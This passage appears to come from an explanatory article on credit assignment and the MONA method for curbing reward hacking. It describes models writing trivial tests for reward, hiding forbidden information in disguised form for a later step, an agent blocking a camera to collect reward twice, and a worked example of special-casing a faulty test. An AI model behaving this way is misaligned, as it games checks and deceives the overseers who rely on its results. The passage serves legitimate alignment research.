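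|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.25 | 0 |

With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, with ten runs each. In a second task, ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information to its later step in disguised form, and MONA did not.

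The +0.25 for trivial tests is their true advantage under the combined reward, so uniform and exact credit both reinforce them on average. MONA prevents the exploit by deliberately leaving this advantage out of the credit, not by estimating the usual credit more precisely.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring the first step by letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task, and the exploitation returned. VinePPO similarly estimates credit from sampled continuations. Such estimates make credit finer by measuring what a step leads to, so they also reward a step for setting up a later exploit.

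*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a third environment, a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the data that the original researchers released, the agent did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training it never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a trained one. In the best version, the agent again never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to do either the exploit or the intended task.

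MONA cannot prevent an exploit that fits within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A long chain of reasoning followed by an answer also counts as one step, so MONA leaves credit within it unchanged. MONA may also prevent a model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems.

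### Exact credit under a faulty test

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of precise credit under a wrong reward, so the effect has to be inferred. Suppose a programming problem includes a test that expects the wrong output, and only a program with a special exception for that test passes every test. The model notices the wrong test in 40% of its responses and exploits it in half of those, or 20% of all responses. The table shows one response that exploits the test, first under the faulty reward and then under a corrected one that gives 1 to honest programs and 0 to exploits. The baseline is the average reward, which is 0.2 under the faulty reward and 0.8 under the corrected one.

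| Part of the response | Exact credit, faulty reward | Uniform credit, faulty reward | Exact credit, corrected reward | Uniform credit, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Writes the correct general method | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Notices that one test is wrong | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Adds an exception for that test | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
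| Adds a cheerful closing comment | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Under the faulty reward, exact credit goes only to the exploit and the observation that led to it. The restatement and the closing comment get none, so such incidental habits would not spread by chance, though they could still spread through shared weights. Like the goblin habit, the exploit would become more common under either rule, probably sooner with exact credit because its updates are less noisy.

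Changing the reward reverses the sign of the credit, which assigning credit more finely cannot do. A model trained to score individual steps could penalise the exception, but its scores would be a second reward, which models can also learn to exploit.

Even with the corrected reward, noticing the wrong test receives −0.3 in this example, although a developer would want the model to notice and report it. Noticing is penalised because this model exploits half of the errors it notices. The penalty shrinks to zero as the model learns to write the honest program after noticing an error. But if the model stops noticing errors before then, it may never learn what to do about them.
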